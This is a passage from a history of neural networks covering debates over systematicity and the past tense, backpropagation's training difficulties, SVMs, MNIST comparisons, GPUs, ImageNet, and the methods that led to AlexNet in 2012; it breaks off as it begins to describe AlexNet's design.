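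The units in a network only excite or inhibit each other, they argued, and nothing prevents training from producing a network that can represent the first thought but not the second. A network that did have the right structure would merely run a symbolic system on different hardware. Their objection was that connectionism fails to explain why every human mind is systematic, not that networks cannot be.

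Paul Smolensky replied that a network can combine parts without using fixed symbols. In the version he later worked out, each person and each role has its own list of numbers. Multiplying every number in a person's list by every number in a role's list gives a table that represents that person in that role. Adding the table for Mary as lover to the table for Paul as loved represents the thought that Mary loves Paul. If the role lists differ enough, a further calculation recovers who plays which role. The network can also represent the same person slightly differently in different contexts. Smolensky thought real concepts vary in this way, and gave the example of coffee, which is not quite the same thing in a cup as elsewhere.

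Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that this shows only that a network can be systematic, not that it has to be. Their logic was right, but the same complaint applies to symbolic systems, because a programmer can easily write one with a rule for "Mary loves Paul" and none for "Paul loves Mary". A symbolic system is systematic only if its rules are well chosen, so both sides needed to explain where the right structure comes from.

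### The past-tense dispute

Also in 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince attacked a model from the PDP volumes, a network that Rumelhart and McClelland had trained to turn English verbs into their past tenses. Children often say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again. The usual explanation was that they discover the rule "add -ed" and apply it too widely. The network went through similar stages without containing any rule.

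Pinker and Prince showed that the resemblance came largely from the training schedule. Rumelhart and McClelland had started with ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 others, most of them regular, all at once. The sudden increase in regular verbs produced the errors, and children experience nothing like it. The network also gave some odd answers, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because it received only the sound of a verb, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses, although English speakers say "rang" and "wrung".

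These faults were serious for the model but less serious for connectionism, because the network was a large perceptron, with no hidden layer and a version of Rosenblatt's learning rule. In the early 1990s, Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman used backpropagation to train networks with hidden units, which made childlike errors even when the vocabulary grew gradually. An extra input for meaning can let a network distinguish "ring" from "wring". Pinker's side continued to argue that regular verbs need a rule, because people readily add "-ed" to words that resemble no verb they know.

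Membership, sales and funding kept growing for at least two years after Pinker and Prince published their critique of neural networks. These figures don't support the account in Edge's *The Neural Net Reloaded*, which claims that Pinker and Prince did to neural networks what Minsky had done earlier, and that the field then faded. Few of the people involved were psychologists, and how children learn past-tense forms such as "went" didn't matter to a bank that wanted a machine to read cheques.

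### Where the disputes stand now

Today's language models have settled the practical part of both disputes. They use past tenses correctly in ordinary English and can identify who loves whom in sentences nobody has written before, although no programmer gave them rules of grammar. But they may have learned something that works like symbols, which Fodor and Pylyshyn would have counted as support for their view.

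In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematicity directly. They taught people a few made-up words, some for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating a circle three times, and then asked for new combinations. People got about 81 percent right. A standard transformer trained on many small invented languages did about as well and made similar mistakes, but it failed on kinds of combination that its training had not prepared it for. This answers the claim that networks need built-in symbols to combine ideas as people do, but it also shows that the network needed this training, as well as its architecture, to become systematic.

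In the same year, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported a failure closer to the example of Mary and Paul. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. It could answer in either direction when the prompt contained the fact. The failure was in recalling facts from its weights, so it is not quite the one Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, but a database of symbols would not have this weakness.

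Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT inflected made-up words less accurately than systems built for the purpose. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied how a language model turns made-up adjectives into nouns ending in "-ness" or "-ity". They reported in 2025 that where usage varied, similarity to known words explained the model's choices better than rules did. Its choices also depended on how often particular words had appeared in its training text, even for regular patterns. These results fit Rumelhart and McClelland's proposal better than a rule-based account, at least as a description of the model. Whether children do the same is still an open question, partly because a language model is trained on far more language than any child hears.

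## Why the second boom stalled in the 1990s

Backpropagation gave researchers a way to train hidden layers, but it did not guarantee that training would finish in a reasonable time or find good weights. Some of the doubts critics raised in the late 1980s turned out to be wrong. However, networks with many layers were hard to train, and by the mid-1990s researchers had a rival method that was easier to use.

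### Training time

Parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of active inputs is odd, has the highest possible order in Minsky and Papert's theory, so it was a natural hard test for backpropagation. In *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, Tesauro and Janssens (1988) measured how the time networks took to learn parity grew with the number of inputs. For n inputs they used 2n hidden units and cycled repeatedly through all 2ⁿ patterns, adjusting the weights after each one. They counted a run as successful when every output was within 0.1 of the right answer.

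Training time depended heavily on the size of the weight changes, the momentum and the size of the starting weights. The researchers therefore looked for the best combination for each network, running each combination 10,000 times for networks with up to five inputs.

| Inputs | Patterns | Presentations needed | Passes through all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 95 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 265 | 33 |
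| 4 | 16 | 1,200 | 75 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,100 | 130 |
| 6 | 64 | 20,000 | 310 |
| 7 | 128 | 100,000 | 800 |
| 8 | 256 | 500,000 | 2,000 |

The figures for seven and eight inputs are accurate only to within about 50 percent, but the trend is clear. Each extra input roughly quadrupled the number of presentations, because it doubled the number of patterns and about doubled the number of passes the network needed through them. At that rate, 20 inputs would take more than five trillion presentations. Tesauro and Janssens concluded that earlier hopes of learning arbitrarily complicated functions had been "overly optimistic", and recommended backpropagation only for problems of low order.

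The measurements were careful, but parity is a poor guide to most practical problems. Changing any single input flips the right answer, so a network that ignores even one input does no better than guessing. Pronouncing English is much less demanding, and NETtalk did fairly well on common words even without hidden units. Tesauro and Janssens also required correct answers for every possible combination of inputs, which they acknowledged was a severe standard. Four years later Tesauro used backpropagation for TD-Gammon, which played well after training on a tiny fraction of all backgammon positions.

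Some of the slowness came from the training procedure. Quickprop, a faster variant of backpropagation, learned eight-input parity in about 170 passes instead of 2,000, although the number of passes still roughly doubled with each extra input.

The experiments also show why many people found backpropagation awkward to use. Increasing the step size, which makes each weight change larger, sped up the successful runs but caused more runs to get stuck. In one series on exclusive-or, it raised the share of stuck runs from 1 percent to 13 percent. The best step size for two inputs was also ten times the best for six, so settings that worked on a small problem did not carry over to a larger one.

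### A proof that training can be hard

Also in 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest of MIT proved that training even a tiny network can be hard. Their network had any number of inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, all with thresholds. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds give the right answer for every example in a list. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one such problem would lead to fast methods for all of them.

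The difficulty is deciding which of the two hidden units should handle which examples. Suppose the output unit switches on only when both hidden units are on. If the right answer for an example is 1, both hidden units must be on. If it is 0, at least one must be off, but it doesn't matter which. Once each example with answer 0 is assigned to a unit that must be off for it, finding the weights for each unit is an easy single-unit problem. But with 50 such examples, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to assign them.

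Blum and Rivest proved that this choice can be as hard as a known NP-complete problem, which is to split a group of people into two teams so that no committee falls entirely within one team. Give each person one input, and use three kinds of training example:

- All inputs are off, and the right answer is 1.
- Only one person's input is on, and the right answer is 0.
- The inputs of all the members of one committee are on, and the right answer is 1.

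A hidden unit that accepts the empty example but rejects a person must give that person a negative weight large enough to switch the unit off. If it rejected every member of a committee, the sum of their weights would be even lower, so it would also reject the committee's example, which it has to accept. So if a network gets all the examples right, putting each person on the team of a unit that rejects them splits every committee.

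The theorem rules out a fast training method that always succeeds on this network, unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions. It does not show that typical problems are hard, and it depends on fixing the number of hidden units at two. With inputs of 0 or 1 and one hidden unit for every training example, a perfect solution always exists and is easy to write down, because a threshold unit can detect a single pattern. That network would only memorise the examples, but it shows that extra units can make finding weights easier. Blum and Rivest pointed out that a more powerful representation can turn a hard training problem into an easy one.

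### Minsky and Papert's epilogue

Minsky and Papert added an epilogue to *Perceptrons* in 1988, in response to the PDP volumes. They doubted that success on toy problems would carry over to large ones. In a passage quoted on the site Quotewise, they kept to their "research conjecture" that no procedure of this type would "work very well on large-scale nets", except on problems of low order "in some appropriate sense". They considered combining many small networks instead of building larger ones.

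The symmetry network of 1986 shows why the concern was reasonable. Its solution for six inputs works for more inputs only if the largest weight doubles with each added pair. With 60 inputs, the largest weight would be more than 500 million times the smallest. But a network with more hidden units can check each pair separately, using small weights, and backpropagation can find solutions of this kind.

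The conjecture was wrong as a forecast. Gradient descent now trains networks with billions of weights from random starting values, and large networks have turned out to be easier to train than small ones in one important respect. At a local minimum, the error must rise in every direction, which becomes less likely as the number of weights grows. Suppose, as a very crude model, that wherever the slope is zero, the error is equally likely to curve up or down along each direction. One such point in 1,024 would be a minimum in a network with ten weights, compared with fewer than one in 10³⁰⁰ in a network with 1,000.

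Real error surfaces are not random in this way, but Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that large networks seem to get stuck mostly at saddle points. A saddle point, like a mountain pass, has a way down, though finding it may take time. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found in 2016 that gradient descent could train standard image networks to fit a large set of pictures almost perfectly even when the labels were random, although those networks learned nothing useful about new pictures.

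The conjecture is hard to refute completely because it exempts problems of low order "in some appropriate sense", and any problem that a network learns can be called low-order. Minsky and Papert were right about parity itself. Gradient descent still fails in practice when the answer depends on the parity of a large, unknown subset of the inputs, because the slope gives almost no information about which inputs matter.

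### Why many layers were hard to train

The doubts about local minima were largely mistaken, but adding layers caused a different problem. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by a weight and a slope at every hidden layer. In a chain with one unit per layer, the signal that reaches the first layer is therefore

δ₁ = δ × w₁h₁(1 − h₁) × w₂h₂(1 − h₂) × … 

where δ is the error signal at the output. The slope h(1 − h) is never more than 0.25, which it reaches when the unit outputs 0.5. If all the weights are 1, ten hidden layers multiply the signal by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. The first layer then learns about a million times more slowly than the last.

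Larger weights don't reliably solve this. With a weight of 8 and an output of 0.5, each layer doubles the signal, so ten layers increase it about a thousandfold and training becomes unstable. But large weights tend to push outputs towards 0 or 1, where the curve is nearly flat. At an output of 0.96, the same weight multiplies the signal by only 0.31.

When layers have many units, each hidden unit adds up the signals passed back from the units it feeds, but the positive and negative contributions largely cancel. In layers of 100 units with random starting weights of about 0.05, each layer typically reduces the signal to an eighth, and ten layers reduce it to about a billionth. The weights in the early layers therefore stay close to their random starting values, which makes these layers much like the fixed random wiring of Rosenblatt's perceptron.

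Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, written in German under Schmidhuber at the Technical University of Munich. He showed that error signals usually shrink or grow exponentially with the number of layers they pass through. Researchers now call the shrinking the vanishing gradient.

Hochreiter was mainly interested in recurrent networks, which feed some of their outputs back in as inputs at the next step. This lets them process speech or text one piece at a time. In training, each step counts as another layer with the same weights, so training on a 50-step sequence is like training a 50-layer network.

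In 1994 Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi showed that a recurrent network faces a conflict between remembering and learning. For example, a unit with a threshold of 4 that feeds its output back to itself through a weight of 8 settles near 0.98 or 0.02, depending on where it starts, so it can store one yes-or-no answer. Near either value, a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step, which protects the memory from noise. But an error signal travelling backward shrinks by the same factor, and after ten steps less than a fifty-millionth of it is left. Bengio and colleagues proved that this conflict affects any recurrent network that stores information in such stable states. In their experiments, training became much less reliable as the sequences got longer.

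Most applications used networks with one or two hidden layers, which remained usable despite vanishing gradients, but the problem took away much of the benefit of adding more. Hinton (2012), in the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, recalled that recurrent networks were both the most exciting use of backpropagation and the most disappointing. Convolutional networks were the main exception, since they worked well with several layers. Without the advantage of depth, most other networks had to compete with much simpler methods.

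### Small datasets

A network can memorise examples without learning a rule that works on new ones. Tesauro (1987) demonstrated this in a companion article, also called *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning*, by training networks on small samples of 32-input parity patterns, which the networks could only memorise. Training time grew steadily with the number of patterns, then rose sharply as the sample approached a critical size.

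A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples that don't hold for other examples. The danger is greater when the network has many weights and few examples, as was common in the 1990s. Ahmad and Tesauro (1988), in *Scaling and Generalization in Neural Networks*, noted that researchers had rules of thumb for how many examples a problem needed, but few rigorous results.

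Researchers could reduce overfitting by using fewer hidden units, adding a penalty for large weights, or stopping training when the error on a separate set of examples began to rise. Each method gave the user another decision to make. Warren Sarle's FAQ for an online neural-network forum had separate entries on early stopping, weight decay, training with noise, combining networks, and the number of hidden layers and hidden units.

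Hinton later blamed the failures of the 1990s on computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small, and badly chosen starting weights. Nobody could have been sure of this at the time, and researchers with a few thousand examples needed a method that worked well on that amount of data.

### Support vector machines

Vladimir Vapnik, who had worked on the theory of learning in the Soviet Union for three decades, developed the support vector machine (SVM) with colleagues at Bell Laboratories in the early 1990s. LeCun's group was building digit-reading networks at the same laboratory.

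The perceptron rule stops as soon as it has separated the training examples, even if the dividing line passes very close to some of them. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the line with the widest margin, which is the distance from the line to the nearest examples. Suppose there is only one input, with an example of one class at 1 and an example of the other at 3. The perceptron rule may put the boundary anywhere between them, but an SVM puts it at 2.

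With labels y of +1 and −1, as in Novikoff's proof, the SVM finds the weights w and threshold θ that minimise

½|w|²

subject to y(w·x − θ) ≥ 1 for every training example x. The nearest examples are then at a distance of 1/|w| from the boundary, so the smallest weights give the widest margin. The quantity to minimise has the shape of a bowl, and each condition cuts off part of the bowl with a flat wall. There is only one lowest point, and standard optimisation methods can find it from any start. The examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine the answer by themselves, and removing any of the others changes nothing. If the classes overlap, a setting usually called C determines how heavily to penalise examples on the wrong side of the margin.

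A straight line still can't solve exclusive-or, so SVMs add features computed from the inputs. With the product x₁x₂ as an extra feature, the sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The product serves the same purpose as the hidden unit in the 1986 network but doesn't need to be trained.

Adding every possible product would normally be far too much work, because a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 16 billion products of up to four pixels. But the best weights are always a weighted sum of the training examples, so the machine needs only the dot products between pairs of examples. For two pictures x and z, the expression (x·z + 1)⁴ equals the dot product of their full lists of 16 billion features, suitably scaled. With this shortcut, called the kernel trick, the computer multiplies 784 pairs of pixel values, adds up the products, adds 1 and raises the result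 to the fourth power.

A wide margin can prevent overfitting even with 16 billion features, because it limits the flexibility of the functions a learner can choose from. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1991) argued that a learner should balance this flexibility against its error on the training examples. The limit holds however many features there are, just as Novikoff's limit on the perceptron's mistakes depends on the margin and not on the number of inputs. No comparable limit was available for a network with more weights than examples, such as LeCun's zip-code reader.

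The blog A History of AI says this theory appealed to companies that needed to know whether a system would work on new data. The guarantees were usually too loose to predict an actual error rate, and engineers had to measure it on separate examples whichever method they used. The practical advantages of SVMs probably mattered more to most users. Someone training an SVM chose a kernel and a value for C, then got the same answer every time. Training a network required choosing the layers, step size, momentum, starting weights and stopping point, and two runs with different random starting weights could give different results.

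Hinton called SVMs a clever reincarnation of perceptrons, because they have fixed features and only one layer of adjustable weights. Their main limitation is therefore that they can't learn layers of features that each build on the one before. Their training time also grows much faster than the number of examples, which was a minor problem with thousands of examples but a serious one with millions.

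### The handwritten-digit comparison

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared the two methods, along with many other classifiers, on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Five years later, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) used the same digits.

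| Method | Year | Distorted copies added to training set | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network | 1998 | Yes | 0.8% |
| Several smaller convolutional networks combined | 1998 | Yes | 0.7% |
| SVM | 1998 | Yes | 0.8% |
| Improved SVM | 2002 | Yes | 0.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer of 800 units | 2003 | No | 1.6% |
| Same network | 2003 | Yes | 0.7% |
| Simple convolutional network | 2003 | Yes | 0.4% |

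A difference of 0.1 percentage points is ten digits out of 10,000, so the 1998 result was effectively a draw. In 2003, the convolutional network beat the best SVM by about 20 digits, a more convincing but still small lead.

Convolutional networks had the advantage of being designed for images. If someone rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, an ordinary SVM or a fully connected network would do just as well as before, but a convolutional network would lose the local patterns it relies on. The distorted copies, which both methods could use, added information about how digits vary. Simard and colleagues made such copies by moving the pixels in smooth, random ways to imitate small movements of the hand. Training on them more than halved the errors of their network with one hidden layer, which supports their view that even 60,000 digits were too few.

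These results suggest that networks did not lose their standing because they performed badly. On the best-known shared test, they were as good as SVMs in 1998 and better in 2003. But digits were a favourable case, with a large dataset and inputs whose layout a designer could exploit. Simard and colleagues thought that standard networks without such a design did about as well as other methods. If two methods did equally well, most people would sensibly choose the one that was easier to use.

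### What declined and what did not

The clearest decline was in neural networks' standing among machine-learning researchers. Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that networks had "fallen out of favor" in research over the previous five years. According to them, the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) found in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" in the title were more likely to be accepted.

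This correlation has no published figures behind it, and it doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced. Papers about networks may have been weaker on average, especially if many came from newcomers applying a familiar method. Simard and colleagues were also arguing for networks, and they blamed the decline on a belief that training required "arcane black magic". But Platt wasn't partisan, since he had invented one of the most widely used methods for training SVMs.

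By 1995, opinion at Bell Laboratories was already divided over neural networks. According to Hinton, Larry Jackel, who led the department where LeCun worked, bet Vapnik that year that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large networks trained on large datasets worked so well. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would still be using such networks. Both men lost, because there was still no such theory in 2000 and people were still using the networks in 2005.

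The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge notes that the first edition of the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, explained backpropagation clearly in 1995 but concluded that networks "don't form a suitable basis for AI in their present form". Yet according to *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, computer scientists of the mid-1990s saw networks as new and exciting. The decline therefore came at different times in different places. Specialists in machine learning turned away in the second half of the 1990s, while some computer science departments were only just starting to teach the subject.

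The evidence on funding and publication is weaker. Communications of the ACM reports that AI grants became harder to get and that attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999. But that decline followed the collapse of the market for expert systems, which were symbolic programs, and it began just as interest in neural networks was growing rapidly. DARPA's neural-network programme continued well into the 1990s. The number of papers on networks did not collapse, and the NIPS figures cover which papers the conference accepted, not how many papers researchers wrote.

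Commercial use grew during the stall. In 1996 the equipment maker NCR began selling cheque-reading machines that used the Bell Laboratories networks. Handwritten digits often touch, so the system tried many ways of cutting an amount into characters. A convolutional network scored the pieces, and the system chose the most likely reading of the whole amount. It read 82 percent of business cheques correctly, misread 1 percent and left 17 percent for people to read.

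LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that the system was reading several million cheques a day. Active Archives estimates that it read more than 10 percent of all American cheques in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Americans wrote about 42 billion cheques in 2000, so that share would be more than ten million a day. Banks also used neural networks to detect credit-card fraud, and psychologists still used them as models of the mind.

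Important research continued too. In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to avoid the vanishing gradient. Its memory cells keep a value by carrying it forward unchanged and adding any new information:

new value = old value + gate × new information

An LSTM memory cell carries its old value forward with a weight of exactly 1 and without passing it through a curve, so an error signal can travel back along this path for any number of steps without shrinking. The network learns when to open the gate, a unit with an output between 0 and 1. A closed gate protects the memory from noise, which avoids the conflict that Bengio and colleagues had described. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained LSTM networks to use information from more than 1,000 steps earlier, but Google did not adopt the design for its voice search until 2015.

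The 1990s count as a stall mainly because neural networks lost standing. In his foreword to a reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) wrote that neural-network research "died again". This describes the mood among machine-learning researchers better than it describes the practical use of networks, since banks were reading cheques every day with networks that Bottou had helped to develop.

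## Faster computers, larger datasets and better training, 1990 to 2012

In 2012 AlexNet, a network with eight trained layers, won the ImageNet contest by such a wide margin that most computer-vision researchers changed methods within two years. AlexNet learned by backpropagation and shared weights across the image, as the zip-code network of 1989 had done. But it used far more computation and data, and several new methods had made networks with many layers easier to train.

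### Computing power

The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much computation it took to train many of the best-known systems since 1950. It measures computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

| System | Year | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| First perceptron | 1957 | 6.9 × 10⁵ |
| Later perceptron from the same laboratory | 1960 | 7.2 × 10⁸ |
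| Backpropagation networks in *Nature* | 1986 | 6.7 × 10⁸ |
| NETtalk | 1987 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Zip-code network | 1989 | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 2.8 × 10¹² |
| Montreal language model | 2000 | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |

The figures are rough estimates. Epoch AI expects the most reliable to be within a factor of three of the true value, and the least reliable within a factor of 30.

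The 1986 networks needed about as much computation as a perceptron did in 1960, so slow computers don't explain why nobody used backpropagation on small problems in the 1960s. Slow computers were a much greater obstacle to large networks. Training AlexNet took about 300,000 times as much computation as training the zip-code network. The zip-code network trained for three days and AlexNet for five or six, so nearly all of the increase came from faster hardware.

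Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found that training computation doubled about every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, roughly as fast as chips improved, and about every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 50-fold increase and the second a two-million-fold increase. The earlier rate is based on only 19 systems, but their choice of systems could not explain such a large difference.

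At the earlier rate, training computation would have grown about 7,000-fold between the zip-code network and AlexNet. The actual increase was about 40 times as large. Graphics processors gave researchers a speed-up of about the same factor, but these estimates are rough, so the close match is partly luck.

### Graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) is a chip designed to draw the scenes in video games, which requires calculating the colours of many pixels at once. Most of these calculations don't depend on each other, so a GPU has hundreds of simple cores that work in parallel. An ordinary processor has a few fast cores and devotes much of its area to storing recent data and controlling which instructions run next.

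Neural networks and video games use similar arithmetic. One layer of AlexNet sends the outputs of 4,096 units to another 4,096 units, which takes about 17 million multiplications for each picture. None of these multiplications depends on the result of another, so a GPU can do many at once and then add up the products. The backward pass uses the same kind of arithmetic.

Dividing training among many ordinary computers was harder. Each change to the weights depends on the previous one, so computers training on different examples have to keep exchanging results, which is slow.

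GPUs also lose time to communication if a program uses them carelessly. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) found in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds. Only 0.5 percent of that time was spent on arithmetic, and the rest was spent moving numbers between the computer's main memory and the graphics card. The researchers therefore kept all the weights on the card and sent the training examples in large batches. Their GPU trained networks 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core processor, with the largest gains for the largest networks. A network with 100 million weights took about a day to train instead of several weeks.

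Until 2007, programmers had to write their calculations as drawing operations to run them on a GPU. Dave Steinkraus and Patrice Simard did this for a small network in 2005, but such early attempts gave only modest gains. In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language similar to C.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, showed how much computing speed alone could achieve. They trained plain, fully connected networks with standard backpropagation on the MNIST digits, distorting the digits in a new way for each pass. Their best network, with five hidden layers and 12 million weights, misclassified only 35 of the 10,000 test digits, fewer than any previous method. Training took 114 hours on a GPU. An ordinary processor, which was about 40 times slower, would have needed about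 six months.

GPUs also made large experiments much cheaper. In 2012 Ranzato, Monga and colleagues used 1,000 machines at Google for three days to train a network on 10 million unlabelled pictures (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). By Epoch AI's estimate, this took only slightly more computation than AlexNet, which trained on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each.

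### A million labelled pictures

Larger networks needed more examples, and labelled datasets had grown slowly. The zip-code network had 7,291 training digits in 1989, and MNIST had 60,000 in 1998. Most sets of labelled photographs in the 2000s were no larger than that. The ImageNet contest of 2010 provided 1,261,406 training pictures, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). Each colour photograph was also much larger, giving AlexNet 150,528 numbers as input, compared with the 784 in an MNIST digit.

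The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li led the project that built ImageNet. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) described the method in *ImageNet*. They took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges about 80,000 noun meanings in a hierarchy, and searched for each one on several image search engines. Search engines return only a limited number of pictures per query, so the team added related words, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They collected an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per category.

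Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check them. The team used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Workers read a definition and picked out the pictures that matched it from a set. Checking pictures is much faster than naming the objects in them, and a person can check up to two a second.

Workers made mistakes and disagreed about difficult categories, so the team asked several people about each picture. The number of votes needed depended on the category. Two "yes" votes and no "no" votes meant a 97 percent chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83 percent chance that it showed a Burmese cat. The program estimated these chances from a sample of pictures that at least ten people had judged, then collected votes on each remaining picture until the answer was certain enough. A separate group of people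 checked 80 categories and found that 99.7 percent of the labels were right.

From 2008 to 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries went through more than 160 million candidate pictures. One person looking at two pictures a second, without a break, would have needed two and a half years to see each one once. Little of this would have been possible in the 1990s, when far fewer photographs were online and there was no large marketplace for such small tasks.

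### Training one layer at a time

More computation and data did not remove the vanishing gradient problem. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a method that worked around it by training each layer separately before using backpropagation on the whole network.

Their method treats each layer as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simpler version of the networks that Hinton had worked on in the 1980s. Its hidden units switch on at random, with probabilities that depend on their weighted sums. As Raina and colleagues describe it, training needs no labels and repeats these steps:

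1. Feed in an example and let each hidden unit switch on or off.
2. Run the same weights in reverse to reconstruct the input from the hidden units.
3. Work out the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
4. Change the weight between input xᵢ and hidden unit hⱼ by

Δwᵢⱼ = η(⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

The angle brackets stand for an average over the examples. A weight rises if its two units are on together more often with real examples than with reconstructions, and falls if they are on together less often. The hidden units gradually come to represent common patterns in the data, because this makes the reconstructions more accurate. The next layer then trains in the same way, with the first layer's outputs as its inputs.

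This pretraining works because no error signal has to travel through the whole network. When backpropagation begins, the early layers already detect useful features, so small adjustments are enough. Unlike Ivakhnenko's layer-by-layer method of 1965, pretraining could learn from unlabelled examples, which were much easier to get.

Pretraining persuaded more people that deep networks were worth trying, but it was not essential. The digit-recognition network that Cireşan and colleagues trained in 2010 without pretraining made slightly fewer errors than the best pretrained one. Faster hardware let them keep training until even the slow-learning layers had improved.

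### Better starting weights

Also in 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal showed that better-chosen random starting weights solved part of the problem. When a unit adds n signals with random signs, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about √n times as large as one signal. Weights of about 1/√n therefore keep signals the same size from layer to layer.

The forward pass depends on the number of units that feed a layer, and the backward pass on the number that it feeds. If these differ, no single size suits both. Glorot and Bengio compromised with a typical size of

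√(2/(n_in + n_out))

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of units on the two sides of the connections. For two layers of 100 units, this gives 0.1. They used units with an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, whose slope is 1 in the middle. At the start of training, each layer then multiplies the error signal by about √100 × 0.1 × 1 = 1, compared with one-eighth for the older curve and weights of 0.05.

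This fixes only the start of training. If the weights grow and push units onto the flat parts of the curve, the signal can still vanish.

### Rectified linear units

Rectified linear units avoid the flat part for large positive sums. Their output is

f(x) = max(0, x)

which is zero for a negative sum and equal to the sum otherwise. The slope is therefore 1 whenever the unit is on. With weights of 1, an error signal can pass back through ten active units unchanged, instead of shrinking at least a millionfold.

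A unit that is off passes back no signal, but different examples turn on different units, so most units still learn from some examples. The corner at zero does no harm in practice because a unit's sum is almost never exactly zero. Researchers in the 1980s were therefore stricter than necessary when they insisted on smooth units.

Vinod Nair and Hinton popularised these units in 2010. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, who built AlexNet, tested them in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. On a set of small pictures, a four-layer network reached a training error of 25 percent six times as fast with rectified units as with S-shaped ones. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without rectified units.

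### Dropout

Even the contest's 1.2 million pictures were few for a network of AlexNet's size. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so all the labels carry about 12 million bits. AlexNet had 60 million weights, which gave it ample capacity to memorise them.

Dropout, which Hinton's group introduced in 2012, switches off each hidden unit in a layer with probability one-half every time the network trains on an example. Suppose two units have learned to cancel each other's mistakes on a few pictures. With dropout, exactly one of them is missing half the time, so this arrangement stops working. Each unit has to learn something useful alongside many combinations of other units.

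Dropout is also a quick way to approximate averaging many networks. Actual averaging usually reduces errors but would take far too long when each network needs days to train. Each random choice of units produces a slightly different network, and all these networks share the same weights. After training, all the units stay on, but their outputs are halved so that the next layer receives about the same total as before. Dropout roughly doubles the number of training steps, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that AlexNet overfitted badly without it.

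### Who kept going

A few university groups did much of this work while neural networks were out of favour. Hinton was in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal, LeCun at New York University from 2003, and Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland. Most of the neural networks from the 2000s in Epoch AI's data came from these four places. Bengio's group trained one of these networks in 2000 to predict the next word of a text, as today's language models do.

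In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a small programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton directed it, and LeCun and Bengio were members. The programme regularly brought scattered researchers together. In 2006 the groups in Toronto, Montreal and New York all published work on pretraining, which suggests that these meetings helped to spread ideas. However, Schmidhuber's group also set records without being part of the programme.

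In 2012, according to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, the leading computer-vision conference still rejected a paper from LeCun's group on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Hinton was a long-standing ally of LeCun's, so this is one side's account of the reviews. But it fits a common belief among vision researchers at the time that a good system had to be carefully designed by hand.

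### The contest of 2012

The ImageNet contest began in 2010. Entrants could make five guesses for each test picture, and a picture counted as an error only if all five were wrong.

Nobody entered a deep network in the first two years of the ImageNet competition, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The winning error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. The leading systems computed hand-designed features, such as summaries of the edges in each part of a picture, and trained a simpler classifier on them.

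Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in 2012 under the team name SuperVision. Their network processed a picture as follows:

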